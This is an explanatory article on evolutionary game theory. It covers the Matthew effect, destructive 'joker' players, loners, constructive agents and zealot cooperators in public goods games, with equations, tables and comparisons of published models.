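# The Matthew effect and the joker effect in public goods games: rewards for success, destructive players and unconditional cooperators

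## The public goods game, its players and the two effects

The public goods game models a group whose members can pay into a common pot. The payments are multiplied by a fixed factor, and every member, including those who paid nothing, takes an equal share of the pot. Economists run the game with volunteers who play for money, while physicists and biologists simulate it with large populations of players. The group does best when everyone pays, yet each member does better by keeping the money and sharing in what the others put in. *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this conflict with a colony of microbes in which some cells use up resources to release a useful chemical and the rest only absorb it.

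Researchers have proposed many changes to the game that sustain contributions, including punishment, rewards for contributors and the option not to play. Two of the more unusual proposals can work without singling out contributors. Under the Matthew effect, players who have already done well receive a larger share of the pot, and in the simplest version it does not matter whether they contributed. The joker effect is the repeated return of contributors after players who only damage the pot appear.

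### The game in numbers

A member who pays in is a cooperator and gives up a cost of 1. A member who pays nothing and still takes a share is a defector. If a group of n players contains m cooperators, the multiplication factor r turns their payments into a pot of rm, and each player receives rm/n. The payoffs are therefore

defector: rm/n

cooperator: rm/n − 1

Take groups of n = 5 and a factor of r = 3, the values with which Arenas, Camacho and colleagues (2011), in *The Joker effect*, first studied jokers. Every possible group then looks like this:

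| Cooperators in the group | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns | The group earns in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | – | 10 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

Five cooperators earn 2 each. If one of them stops paying, that player's payoff rises by 0.4 to 2.4, while the other four drop to 1.4 each, a total loss of 2.4. The gain from not paying is 0.4 in every row, because a payment of 1 returns only 3/5 = 0.6 to the person who made it, whatever the others do. So everyone has a reason to stop, and if all five do, they earn nothing.

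Each unit a player contributes returns r/n to that player. When r is below 1, the pot shrinks and contributing leaves the group worse off. When r is above n, contributing is profitable even for a selfish player. The dilemma exists between these limits, though the upper one is somewhat higher in small populations. Arenas and colleagues show that in a population of M players, defectors out-earn cooperators up to r = n(M − 1)/(M − n), which is about 5.2 for groups of five in a population of 100. This happens because evolution favors players who earn more than others, and in a small population a defector also lowers the average payoff of the cooperators it competes with.

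### How strategies spread

Evolutionary models do not assume that players calculate. Each player has a strategy, and strategies that earn more become more common, through reproduction in biology and through copying in a society. If x is the fraction of cooperators in a very large population, and P_C and P_D are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors, the replicator equation is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(P_C − P_D)

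The left side is the rate at which the fraction of cooperators changes. It is positive when cooperators earn more than defectors and negative when they earn less. The factor x(1 − x) makes change slow when one strategy is rare and zero when it is absent, since a strategy nobody uses cannot spread. An equivalent form, dx/dt = x(P_C − P), where P is the average payoff of the whole population, extends to any number of strategies. Modellers often add a small mutation term, which lets a few players change strategy at random so that no strategy dies out.

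In the running example, if groups form at random, a player's four partners include 4x cooperators on average. A defector then earns 0.6 × 4x = 2.4x. A cooperator earns the same plus 0.6 from its own contribution, minus the 1 it contributes. The difference is −0.4 for every value of x, so the equation becomes dx/dt = −0.4x(1 − x), and cooperators decline in any population that contains both types. Starting from a population that is half cooperators, the fraction falls to 10% after about 5.5 units of time and to 1% after about 11.5. The average payoff, which is 2x, falls from 1 to 0.02 over the same period.

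The replicator equation deals in averages. Simulations follow individuals, and for them most physicists use an imitation rule. The computer picks a player and one of that player's neighbours at random, works out both payoffs, and lets player y copy the strategy of player x with probability

W = 1 / (1 + exp[(P_y − P_x)/K])

Here P_x and P_y are the two payoffs, and K measures noise, meaning errors of judgement or chance variation in what players earn. If the payoffs are equal, the probability that y copies x is 0.5. *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games* (Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó, 2009) sets K to 0.5 for groups of five. At that value, if x earns 1 more than y, y copies x with probability 0.88 and x mistakenly copies y with probability 0.12. If K is 10, the same difference in payoff raises the probability that y copies x only from 0.50 to 0.52.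 As K approaches zero, the player with the higher payoff is always copied.

The inverse of K is the selection strength. Under weak selection, the probability of copying is close to one half, and payoffs shift it only slightly. A lone cooperator in a population of N then takes over with a probability near 1/N, the value it would have if payoffs had no influence, and theorists ask whether the game moves that probability above or below 1/N. Under stronger selection, cooperators and defectors can coexist for a very long time, and the natural question is how many of each remain.

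### Who plays with whom

The calculation above assumed a well-mixed population, in which each group is a new random sample from the whole population. This is the simplest assumption, but it is hard on cooperators, because they meet defectors as often as defectors meet each other.

On a square lattice, each player is linked to its four nearest neighbours. The grid usually wraps around so that no player is at an edge. Each player belongs to five overlapping groups, one centred on itself and one on each neighbour. Its payoff is the sum over all five, so it depends on the choices of twelve other players, eight of whom are not direct neighbours. Szolnoki and colleagues found that these indirect links change the effect of noise. In two-player games the effect depends on the type of lattice, but in larger groups it is similar across lattices, and cooperators do best when noise is low.

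Cooperators can survive on a lattice because copying is local. A player who copies a neighbouring cooperator is then a cooperator beside another one, so cooperators form clusters and mostly contribute to groups that contain other cooperators. In the running example, suppose cooperators fill one half of the grid and defectors the other, with a straight border between them. A cooperator at the border earns 5.8 from its five groups, while the defector facing it earns only 4.2, because most of that defector's groups contain few or no cooperators. Defectors at such a border therefore tend to copy cooperators, although defectors still earn more than cooperators within any single group.

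Clusters are also vulnerable to defectors that appear inside them. A single defector deep inside a block of cooperators earns 2.4 from each of its five groups, 12 in all, while its cooperating neighbours earn 8.8, so they tend to copy it. Once one of them has, the two defectors earn only 10.8 each, because each lowers the other's payoff in the groups they share. Whether cooperators survive on the lattice depends on whether they gain ground along the borders faster than defectors open holes, which depends on r. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) gives the thresholds for groups of five at an intermediate selection strength: cooperators survive only if r exceeds 3.74 and eliminate defectors only if it exceeds 5.49. The running example, with r = 3, is below both thresholds, so cooperators die out on the lattice as they do in a well-mixed population. If a model with r = 3 and the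 same noise does sustain them, the cause is whatever that model has added.

Keeping the same neighbours lets cooperators form compact clusters, but these clusters help only when payoffs influence players' choices strongly enough. *Cooperation in regular lattices* (2022) describes simulations that kept the group size fixed but drew every player's partners afresh from the whole population at each step. Cooperators could not build compact clusters and won only when r exceeded the group size, so small groups alone do not provide the benefit. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (2024) derives an equation for networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours, selection is very weak and players compare payoffs in pairs. This equation is the well-mixed equation multiplied by a positive constant, so under these conditions fixed neighbours change how fast cooperation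 declines but not the outcome.

Real social networks are not much like grids. In a heterogeneous network, a few players, the hubs, have many more links than the rest. A player with k neighbours takes part in k + 1 groups, so hubs play far more games than others, and groups differ in size. A cooperator can either pay the full cost in every group or split one fixed cost across all of them, a choice that does not arise on a lattice. Perc and colleagues report that unequal numbers of links help cooperation markedly only when cooperators split the cost.

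### Where the Matthew effect got its name

The term "Matthew effect" comes from the sociology of science. In the early 1960s Harriet Zuckerman interviewed Nobel laureates in the United States, who repeatedly told her that famous scientists receive too much credit for their work and unknown ones too little for similar work. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton, in *The Matthew Effect in Science*, named the pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, "For unto every one that hath shall be given", which goes on to take from those who have not even what they have. Merton found the pattern mainly where a well-known and an unknown scientist wrote a paper together or made the same discovery independently. Twenty years later, in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, he conceded that the first paper had drawn so heavily on Zuckerman's interviews that she should have been a co-author.

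According to *The Matthew effect in empirical data* (Perc, 2014), the physicist and historian of science Derek de Solla Price saw the same pattern in citations between scientific papers a few years before Merton named it. Price called it cumulative advantage. Network scientists call it preferential attachment, meaning that a newcomer to a network tends to link to those who already have many links.

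Price also distinguished one-sided from two-sided cumulative advantage, which matters for games. *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976) models success as draws from an urn that starts with one red and one black ball. A red ball counts as a success and goes back with another red one, so the chance of success is 1/2 at first, 2/3 after one success and 3/4 after two. A black ball goes back alone, so a failure doesn't change the odds. Price thought this one-sided version was right for citations, because nothing happens to a paper when nobody cites it. In the two-sided version, a black ball goes back with another black one, so each failure makes the next more likely, which is closer to the whole verse.

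The Matthew effect entered the public goods game in a two-sided form. In *Success-driven distribution of public goods promotes cooperation but preserves defection* (Perc, 2011), every player has a share factor that starts at 1 and multiplies what the player would otherwise receive from the pot. When player y copies player x, the factor of x rises by a fixed amount and the factor of y falls by the same amount. In a group of five cooperators with r = 3, a player with a factor of 1.2 earns 1.2 × 3 − 1 = 2.6, while one with a factor of 0.8 earns 1.4. Success means being copied, regardless of who contributed, so a copied defector's factor rises by as much as a copied cooperator's.

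Such growth cannot go on forever. Merton warned that gaps widen only until some opposing process dampens them, and that it is a mistake to assume exponential growth over a limited stretch will continue. The game also limits this growth, because a player whose factor equals the group size already takes the entire pot.

### Players who destroy and players who always give

Arenas and colleagues added a joker to the game, a player who contributes nothing, takes nothing from the pot and inflicts a damage d on the cooperators and defectors who share it. Cooperation returns, in a repeating cycle, only because jokers displace defectors.

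The result depends on the jokers' destruction. If d is zero, a joker merely abstains, and Arenas and colleagues found that cooperators go extinct. Earlier models included loners, who also stay out of the game but live on a small income from elsewhere and harm nobody.

A different type of player cooperates whatever the others do. The literature calls such players unconditional cooperators, zealots, committed cooperators or stubborn cooperators, but "unconditional" has two meanings. *Conditional strategies and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games* (2012) uses it for players who contribute regardless of how many others in the group are willing to, in contrast to players who contribute only if enough others are. These unconditional players ignore what others contribute in a given round, but they can still copy a successful defector and stop contributing. Every ordinary cooperator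 in the running example is unconditional in this weak sense. A zealot is unconditional in a stronger sense and keeps contributing whatever its payoff.

In a group with four defectors and r = 3, a zealot loses 0.4 every round and gives each defector 0.6. A joker with d = 0.4 in the same position earns 0 and takes 0.1 from each defector, which makes defecting worse than staying out. Because the two types affect defectors in opposite ways, evidence that one helps cooperation is not evidence about the other.

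### Three kinds of advantage

Models and experiments on the Matthew effect differ in the kind of success they reward. A single round of the running example, with four cooperators and one defector, shows the differences.

A reward for payoff goes to whoever has earned more, here the defector, with 2.4 against 1.4. Cooperators can benefit from such a rule only indirectly, for example if they cluster and so earn more than the defectors at a border. A reward for reputation depends on a public score of past conduct. If the score counts contributions, the four cooperators receive the reward although they earned less. This rule favours cooperation by design, but it leaves open whether the score is accurate and who pays for the reward.

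The remaining kind accumulates as wealth. After ten such rounds the defector holds 24 and each cooperator 14, and this difference becomes an advantage once wealth can buy something, such as a larger stake or a larger claim on the next pot. Unlike the latest payoffs, wealth carries over from earlier rounds, so one bad round does not erase it. The distribution of wealth also depends on how gains grow with holdings. Perc writes the gain in a short time as proportional to x^γ, where x is what a member already has. If γ = 1, gains are proportional to holdings and the result is a power law, a distribution with a few very large values and many small ones. If γ is greater than 1, a single member ends up with nearly everything.

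Merton's scientists benefited from a reputation for achievement rather than generosity. Price's example of a millionaire who gains extra income more easily than a beggar concerns wealth. The share factor in Perc's game falls between payoff and wealth. It depends on payoff because higher payoffs make copying more likely, but like wealth it builds up over time and can shrink.

### What each method can show

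With equations, one can work out what follows from a set of assumptions for all values of r and d at once, and often why, but the results hold only under those assumptions. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) reviews what theorists can now solve for populations with fixed links. In a two-player game where a cooperator pays c to give a neighbour b, and neighbours compete to fill each vacant place, a well-known result is that cooperation is stable if b/c exceeds the number of neighbours. The derivation assumes an infinite population, the same number of links for every player, no triangles of mutual neighbours and weak selection. Coalescent theory, a newer method, gives exact results on any network, but only for weak selection and fairly simple games, and it takes a lot of computation. The largest population in the literature that Wang and colleagues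 cite has about 5,000 members, while an ordinary laptop can simulate a lattice of 160,000.

Simulations can handle strong selection and almost any rule a modeller can write down, but they only show what happens at the settings tried, and the cause is often open to interpretation. They can also mislead if the population is small, because a strategy can die out by accident. Perc and colleagues therefore recommend lattices of 200 to 1,600 players a side and runs of 10,000 to a million rounds of updating. The danger grows with three or more strategies, which every model with jokers has. Some stable arrangements need space and time to form, and a small simulation may instead settle into an arrangement that a single newcomer would overturn.

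Neither method shows that people behave as the models assume. Perc and colleagues admit that most work on structured populations has at best a very indirect relation to any particular experiment, and Szolnoki and colleagues acknowledge that even the baseline prediction of widespread defection does not match experimental results. In the laboratory, experimenters can randomly assign people to games with and without a reward, so that a difference in payments has a known cause. They can also test the imitation rule. But laboratory groups are small and play at modest stakes for a few dozen rounds, too few to observe a strategy spreading through a population over thousands of updates.

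Field studies deal with rewards that people care about, such as money, prizes and standing. A field experiment that assigns early success at random can show that success itself leads to more success, but it seldom includes a common pot, so it is much more relevant to the Matthew effect than to cooperation. Records of real careers and fortunes cover more people over longer periods but leave the cause uncertain. Perc points out that the absence of a power law or a similarly heavy-tailed distribution counts against the Matthew effect, but the presence of a power law is only consistent with it, because many other processes produce one. Measuring the effect directly requires dated records that show how fast each person's total grew, given how large it already was.

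## Equations for jokers who destroy the public good

Jokers join the ordinary game as a third type of player. If a random group of n players has m cooperators and j jokers, S = n − j players remain to share the pot, and Arenas and colleagues give the payoffs as

defector: (rm − dj)/S

cooperator: (rm − dj)/S − 1

joker: 0

Each joker removes d from the pot of rm, and the players who are not jokers split the result equally. If the result is negative, they split the loss. A cooperator always earns 1 less than a defector in the same group, as in the ordinary game.

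A joker destroys d, but it also leaves the rest of the group the share that a defector in its place would have taken. The table shows both effects for the running example of n = 5 and r = 3, with d = 0.4.

| Cooperators | Defectors | Jokers | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1.4 | – |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.4 | – |
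| 0 | 4 | 1 | – | −0.1 |

Between the top two rows, a joker replaces a defector, and everyone else earns 0.2 more because the defector took 1.2 out of the pot while the joker destroys only 0.4. In general, a joker reduces the others' payoffs by less than a defector would whenever d is below rm/n. With these numbers, that is true of every group with at least one cooperator. In groups without cooperators there is nothing to share, so a joker leaves the others worse off than a defector would.

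### Which players can displace which

Arenas and colleagues start with an invasion analysis. They take a population of one type, change one player to another type, and ask whether the newcomer earns more on average than the residents. If so, the new type can spread. The results for the six possible cases in a population of 100 are as follows.

| Newcomer | Everyone else | Newcomer earns | Others earn on average | Does the newcomer spread? |
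|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | Cooperators | 2.4 | 1.98 | Yes |
| Cooperator | Defectors | −0.4 | 0.02 | No |
| Joker | Defectors | 0 | −0.004 | Yes |
| Defector | Jokers | −1.6 | 0 | No |
| Cooperator | Jokers | 0.4 | 0 | Yes |
| Joker | Cooperators | 0 | 2.00 | No |

Defectors displace cooperators, jokers displace defectors, and cooperators displace jokers, as in rock, paper, scissors. Surprisingly, a lone cooperator does better than the four jokers in its group. It contributes 1 to the pot, which becomes 3, and the jokers take no share. They destroy 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 of it, so the cooperator is left with 3 − 1.6 − 1 = 0.4, while each joker gets 0.

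Writing the same sum with letters gives the condition for the cycle. A lone cooperator among n − 1 jokers earns r − (n − 1)d − 1, which is positive if

r > 1 + (n − 1)d

In the running example the right-hand side is 2.6, so r = 3 is enough. With d = 0.6 it rises to 3.4, and a lone cooperator earns 3 − 2.4 − 1 = −0.4. Even then, in a large population of only cooperators and jokers, cooperators earn more than jokers as long as they make up more than about 7% of the players. But defectors displace the cooperators, jokers displace the defectors, and new cooperators then appear one at a time, too few to recover, so only jokers remain.

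Rearranging the condition gives d < (r − 1)/(n − 1). For r = 3 the limit is 0.5 in groups of five, 0.22 in groups of ten and 0.04 in groups of fifty, so in large groups the effect occurs only if each joker does very little damage. When r < n, the limit is also below r/n, so wherever the cycle exists, a joker does less harm than a defector would to a group that contains a cooperator.

### The cycle in a very large population

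An invasion analysis shows which type wins each contest but not how the population moves when all three are present. For that, Arenas and colleagues use the replicator equation with a mutation term. For the fraction x of cooperators it reads

dx/dt = x(P_C − P) + μ(1 − 3x)

Defectors and jokers have equations of the same form. In the mutation term, μ is the rate at which players of one type switch at random to each of the other two. Cooperators lose 2μx this way and gain μ(1 − x), a net change of μ(1 − 3x).

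Without mutation, the population moves from nearly all cooperators to nearly all defectors to nearly all jokers and back. On every round it comes closer to each extreme and stays there longer, so the rounds lengthen without limit. A little mutation stops this by keeping some players of every type present. The population then settles into a stable limit cycle, a loop of fixed size and period that it reaches from almost any starting mix. The loop grows when jokers do more damage, within the limit above, and shrinks when mutation becomes more common. At a mutation rate of about 0.01 the loop disappears, and the population settles at a constant mix of the three types.

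The average payoff explains the timing of the cycle. Each cooperator adds r − 1 to the total, and each joker subtracts d unless everyone else in its group is a joker too. If z is the fraction of jokers, the average payoff in the running example is

P = 2x − 0.4z(1 − z⁴)

Jokers earn 0, so apart from mutation they spread only while P is negative, which requires cooperators to be nearly absent. Even then jokers spread slowly at first, with a growth rate of about 0.4z, because a few jokers do little harm to a large population of defectors. By contrast, defectors in a population of cooperators have an advantage of 0.4 however few they are.

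Cooperators start to earn more than defectors once jokers make up more than about 41% of the population. By then many groups have so few non-jokers that a player who contributes gets back more than it put in.

A rough calculation from the equations suggests that, at a mutation rate of 0.001, jokers need about π/(2√(dμ)) ≈ 80 units of time to become common among defectors, and defectors need about 13 to overrun the cooperators. Including the transitions, a full cycle takes roughly 115 units, and cooperators are in the majority for about a tenth of it. Arenas and colleagues likewise describe the bursts of cooperation as short. Inside the cycle there is also a point where all three types earn 0, with about 8% cooperators, 51% defectors and 41% jokers. When mutation is rare, the population moves away from this point and onto the cycle.

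### Loners, and jokers who do no damage

*Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, by Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, introduced a third type, the loner, who stays out of the game. Suppose loners earn 0.5. Defectors among themselves earn 0 and cooperators among themselves earn 2, so loners displace defectors but not cooperators. Once most players are loners, the few who still play are in small groups, where a player earns more by contributing than by defecting. The types therefore replace each other in the same order as in the joker model.

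The loner game's cycles differ from those of the joker game. According to EvoLudo, a website with interactive models of evolutionary games, the loner game has a mixed equilibrium when r is above 2, and the population circles it on a closed orbit. The starting mix determines the orbit, and the population stays on it. Arenas and colleagues point out that any mutation replaces these cycles with a constant mixture, while in the joker game mutation gives the cycle its fixed size.

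Jokers have no income, so they can displace defectors only by pushing defectors' payoffs below 0, which requires a positive d. If d is 0, defectors earn more than jokers while any cooperators remain, and both earn 0 once there are none. Nothing then drives defectors out, so cooperators disappear and the population settles into a majority of defectors and some harmless jokers. The loner game with an income of 0 is identical to this case.

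### Populations of a hundred and a thousand players

Requejo, Camacho and colleagues (2012), in *Stability and robustness analysis of cooperation cycles driven by destructive agents*, simulated populations of 100 and 1,000 players with n = 5, r = 3 and d = 0.4, and also solved the equations for finite populations numerically. They compared three updating rules:

- Strict imitation: a random player looks at another random player and copies it if it earned more, however small the difference.
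- Proportional imitation: the same, except that the chance of copying is proportional to the difference in payoff.
- The Moran rule: a player with a high payoff is more likely to serve as the model, but anyone can, and the copy replaces a random other player.

The cycle of cooperators, defectors and jokers appeared under every rule and at both sizes, but the length of each phase varied. When mutation was rarer than about one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 updates, depending on the rule, the population spent nearly all its time in uniform states, with more than 95% of players of one type. At somewhat higher rates it spent about as much time in mixed states as in uniform ones, and in one run cooperators never rose above 80%. At still higher rates uniform states became very rare and defectors dominated.

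In the limit of very rare mutation, the population's long-run behaviour under the two imitation rules can be calculated exactly. The population stays uniform until a mutant appears, which always takes over if its type can invade and otherwise always fails. Each of the three uniform states therefore lasts equally long on average, and the population spends a third of its time in each. This holds for any damage d with 0 < d < 0.5.

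A population of cooperators earns 2 per player per round. A population of defectors earns 0, and so does a population of jokers, who have nobody to harm. Averaged equally over these three states, the long-run payoff is 2/3 ≈ 0.67, a third of what permanent cooperation would yield. Each state lasts a long time. At a mutation rate of one in 100,000, the first defector takes an average of 100,000 updates to appear, or 1,000 per player in a population of 100. The first joker, and then the first cooperator, take just as long.

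Proportional imitation produces these equal thirds only at much lower mutation rates than strict imitation does, because a joker's advantage over defectors is so small (0.004 for the first joker among 100 players) that defectors rarely copy jokers. At ordinary mutation rates, the share of defectors under proportional imitation is more than a third.

The Moran rule depends on the selection strength s, here the weight of the game's payoff against a fixed baseline of 1. Requejo and colleagues found the population cooperative almost half of the time for s between 0.005 and 0.05, and about a quarter of the time under stronger selection. Some of this comes from chance, since each of the three types would prevail a third of the time if payoffs had no influence. With only cooperators and defectors, each would prevail half of the time by chance, but at s = 0.05 the same rule leaves a population of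 100 cooperative only about 11% of the time. Jokers therefore make a large difference at that strength.

### Two players, and what a lone cooperator earns

The cycle depends on a lone cooperator being able to multiply its own contribution. In the joker model, a cooperator surrounded by jokers pays in 1 and takes out r. In loner models, a single willing participant usually cannot play and receives the loner's income instead. If the joker model used such a rule and paid a lone participant 0, a single cooperator among jokers would only tie with them. Two cooperators in the same group of five would still earn 1.4 each, so cooperation could return, but the first cooperators would have to survive by chance.

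Khatun, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Stability of pairwise social dilemma games*, studied jokers in two-player games with even harsher payoffs. A cooperator who meets a joker gets no return on its contribution and suffers the damage, so it earns −d, the same as a defector. Jokers earn 0 or, in a second version, a small income. Under these payoffs, cooperators can never displace a population of jokers. Jokers did not bring cooperation back in the prisoner's dilemma, the two-player game closest to the public goods game. They could also do harm in games where cooperation normally prevails, because the population could end up consisting only of jokers.

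Arenas and colleagues proved that their model has the joker cycle even for n = 2, although Khatun and colleagues contrast their own result with what happens in multiplayer games. The two studies disagree mainly because they give different payoffs to a cooperator who meets a joker, and group size has little to do with it. With r = 1.8 and d = 0.4, the cooperator earns 1.8 − 0.4 − 1 = 0.4 in the 2011 model and −0.4 in the 2024 one. Which version is more realistic depends on the good. Someone can benefit from draining a field alone, but gets nothing from trying to move a heavy object alone.

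In the prisoner's dilemma with jokers who have no income, a population of defectors is not stable, although Khatun and colleagues (2024) report it as a stable outcome alongside a population of jokers. By their own payoff table, jokers earn exactly 0 and defectors earn slightly less than 0 whenever any jokers are present, so jokers gain ground, though very slowly at first.

### Constructive agents

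*The dual role of constructive agents in public goods games* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced constructive agents, the opposite of jokers. Both stay out of the game and earn 0, but constructive agents give the participants a benefit d₂ to share, while jokers inflict a damage d₁. Constructive agents alone do not promote cooperation. The benefit raises the payoff of defectors above 0, so defectors displace constructive agents, and defectors still earn more than cooperators.

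When jokers are also present, the outcome depends on how the benefit compares with the damage. Dong and colleagues used n = 5, r = 3.5, a mutation rate of 0.005 and a damage of d₁ = 3, and raised the benefit d₂ step by step. This damage is far more than cooperators can survive when jokers are the only non-participants. Jokers and constructive agents earn the same and mutate at the same rate, so they tend to become equally common. The average harm done by a non-participant is then (d₁ − d₂)/2, which accounts for all four outcomes.

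| Benefit d₂ | Average harm per non-participant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1.175 | Only jokers and constructive agents remain |
| 1.65 | 0.675 | All four types rise and fall in a cycle, and cooperation returns |
| 3 | 0 | Defectors coexist with jokers and constructive agents |
| 4.5 | −0.75 | Defectors dominate |

In the top row, the average harm is too great for cooperators to return. In the second row, it is close to 0.625, the most a lone cooperator can withstand when r = 3.5, and mutation supplies enough cooperators to get past that limit. Once the benefit equals the damage, non-participants no longer hurt defectors on average, so nothing drives defectors out. If the benefit exceeds the damage, non-participants help defectors and the joker effect disappears.

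Dong and colleagues first wrote that constructive agents can "amplify" the jokers' ability to sustain cooperation. They rightly dropped this claim in the revised version, *Constructive agents nullify the ability of destructive agents to foster cooperation* (2024). Constructive agents restore the cycle only where jokers are too destructive to sustain it themselves. Where a cycle already exists, a larger benefit lowers its peaks of cooperation.

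### Does the cycle survive when mutation is very rare?

Dong and colleagues also varied the mutation rate, with a damage of 3 and a benefit of 1.5. Cooperators peaked at 92% of the population at a rate of 0.005, but at only 18.8% at 0.01. The cycle disappeared at a rate of 0.1 and also at 10⁻⁸, where defectors made up nearly the whole population. This last result seems to contradict Requejo and colleagues, who found the cycle clearest when mutations are very rare, with cooperators dominant a third of the time.

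The two results concern different populations. Among 100 players, the first joker is 1% of the population however rare mutation is. If jokers have any advantage, strict imitation spreads them through the whole population, and rare mutation only delays the first one's appearance. In an infinite population, mutation produces jokers continuously, as a tiny share of the population. At a rate of 10⁻⁸, that share is so small that the jokers' advantage, which is proportional to it, is almost nil. By the same rough calculation as before, non-participants need about 13,000 units of time to become common with Dong and colleagues' values, so a simulation that stops earlier shows only defectors.

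With Dong and colleagues' values, cooperators face a second obstacle. The average harm per non-participant is 0.75, above the limit of 0.625, so a lone cooperator among non-participants would lose 0.5. At a mutation rate of 0.005, there are always enough cooperators to overcome this. At 10⁻⁸ there are too few, and when the defectors finally decline, the equations lead to a population of non-participants with no cooperators.

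In the original joker model, with r = 3 and d = 0.4, a lone cooperator makes a profit and the cycle exists at any small mutation rate, but it becomes very lopsided in an infinite population. At a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸, the defectors' phase lasts about 25,000 units of time and the cooperators' phase about 40. The cycle is therefore robust in the sense that it exists in both finite and infinite populations, but cooperators prevail for a third of the time only in finite ones.

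### Non-participants and punishers

The most recent extension adds cooperators who also punish. Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment*, modelled a finite, well-mixed population of cooperators, defectors, non-participants and punishers. Punishers contribute and also pay 0.3 to take 1 from each defector in their group. Non-participants receive a payoff for leaving, which can be negative, and each adds to the pot or takes from it. A joker in this model is a non-participant who receives 0 and takes from the pot.

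With a payoff of 1 for leaving, punishers prevailed more than half of the time from r = 2 upwards if non-participants had no effect on the pot. This threshold fell to r ≈ 1.4 if each non-participant added 1 to the pot, and rose above 3 if each destroyed 1. At r = 3, the destruction left the population in a state of non-participation 85% of the time, and punishers prevailed 13% of the time.

The result reverses when the payoff for leaving is lower. With a payoff of 0.5 and r = 3, defectors took over completely when non-participants added 1 to the pot, while punishers dominated when non-participants destroyed 1. With damage, punishers persisted even when leaving carried a small penalty, up to about 0.3. As in the joker effect, defecting has to be worse than leaving, and either an income for those who leave or damage to those who stay can make it so. When both are at full strength, leaving becomes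 so attractive that hardly anyone comes back.

### Does destruction promote cooperation?

Arenas and colleagues conclude that indiscriminate destruction "promotes cooperation". This is true in the sense that cooperation keeps returning when jokers are present, whereas without them, and with very rare mutation, the population ends up as defectors and stays that way. The value of this cooperation depends on the setting, as the average payoffs for n = 5, r = 3 and d = 0.4 show.

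| Setting | How much cooperation | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No jokers, very rare mutation | None | 0 |
| 100 players, either imitation rule, very rare mutation | A third of the time | 0.67 |
| 100 players, Moran rule, very rare mutation | A quarter to almost half of the time | 0.5 to 1 |
| Infinite population, mutation rate 0.001 | About a tenth of the time | About 0.2 |
| Infinite population, mutation rate 0.05 | 13% of players at all times | 0.21 |
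| Everyone cooperates | Always | 2 |

In the row for a mutation rate of 0.05, there is no cycle, and solving the equations gives a constant mixture of 13% cooperators, 73% defectors and 14% jokers. Without jokers, mutation alone keeps 11% of the players cooperating, and the average payoff is 0.22. The jokers therefore add only two percentage points of cooperation, and the damage they do cancels the benefit.

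When the population cycles, the damage jokers do lowers payoffs only a little. The average payoff formula gives a minimum of about −0.21 per player, when jokers make up two thirds of the population and defectors the rest, compared with 2 in a cooperative population. The population loses more from the time it spends as jokers, producing nothing. But it also produces nothing as defectors before that, so in these models jokers take little from a population that has already lost its cooperators. Jokers also do nothing to make cooperation last once it returns, because a population of cooperators is exactly as vulnerable to the first defector as it was before.

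The effect also depends on jokers losing nothing by doing damage. In a population of 100 defectors, the first joker has a payoff advantage of only 0.004, so if doing damage lowered its payoff by as little as 0.01, it would earn less than the defectors and its type would not spread by imitation. The advantage is even smaller in larger populations. Arenas and colleagues, and later Requejo and colleagues, relate the model to common enemies, predators, wars and revolutions. These do arise without having to earn more than anyone, but they are then outside events, whereas the model's jokers are players whose numbers rise and fall with their payoffs. The equations show that cooperation can recover after destruction clears away defectors, but they do not explain why anyone would destroy at a loss to themselves.

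## Models of players who always cooperate

Zealots don't make defection less attractive, because defectors share in their contributions. A fixed minority of zealots can still change what the other players do, depending mostly on how those players choose whom to copy and whether they keep the same neighbours.

Let z be the zealots' share of the population and x the share of ordinary cooperators. The remaining 1 − z − x are defectors. Zealots never switch strategies, while ordinary players can switch between cooperating and defecting.

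### Why the replicator equation leaves zealots without followers

In random groups, zealots count as cooperators among a player's partners, so the average payoffs in the running example become

defector: 2.4(x + z)

ordinary cooperator: 2.4(x + z) − 0.4

If 10% of the players are zealots, they add 0.24 to the payoffs of both cooperators and defectors, so the gap between the two stays at 0.4. In general the gap is 1 − r/n. It stays constant because the game is linear, meaning that each contribution adds the same amount to the pot however many others contribute.

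If y is the fraction of ordinary players who cooperate, the replicator equation for these players is dy/dt = −0.4y(1 − y). This is the same equation as without zealots, so ordinary cooperators still die out at the same rate.

The same thing happens if players copy only those who earn more on average. A zealot always earns 0.4 less than a defector, so defectors never copy zealots.

### A worked example with imperfect copying

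Under the imitation rule that most simulations use, players sometimes copy someone who earns less. The following worked example, which is not a published result, applies that rule to the linear game with selection strength b = 1/K. Each player compares their average payoff with that of a player drawn at random from the whole population, including zealots.

A defector who meets a cooperator of either kind switches with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.4b)). An ordinary cooperator who meets a defector switches with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.4b)), which is larger by a factor of exp(0.4b). The two flows are

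into cooperation: (1 − z − x)(x + z) / (1 + exp(0.4b))

out of cooperation: (1 − z − x)x / (1 + exp(−0.4b))

They balance when x + z = x exp(0.4b). Solving for x, and writing the gap in its general form, gives

x = z / (exp(b(1 − r/n)) − 1)

Below this level more players join than leave, and above it the reverse is true, so the population reaches it from any starting point. If the formula gives more than 1 − z, more players always join than leave, and every ordinary player ends up cooperating. The results for n = 5 and r = 3 are as follows.

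| Selection strength b | Chance that a defector copies a cooperator it meets | Ordinary cooperators if 10% are zealots | Zealots needed for everyone to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49% | 90% (everyone else) | 4% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 45% | 18% |
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 33% |
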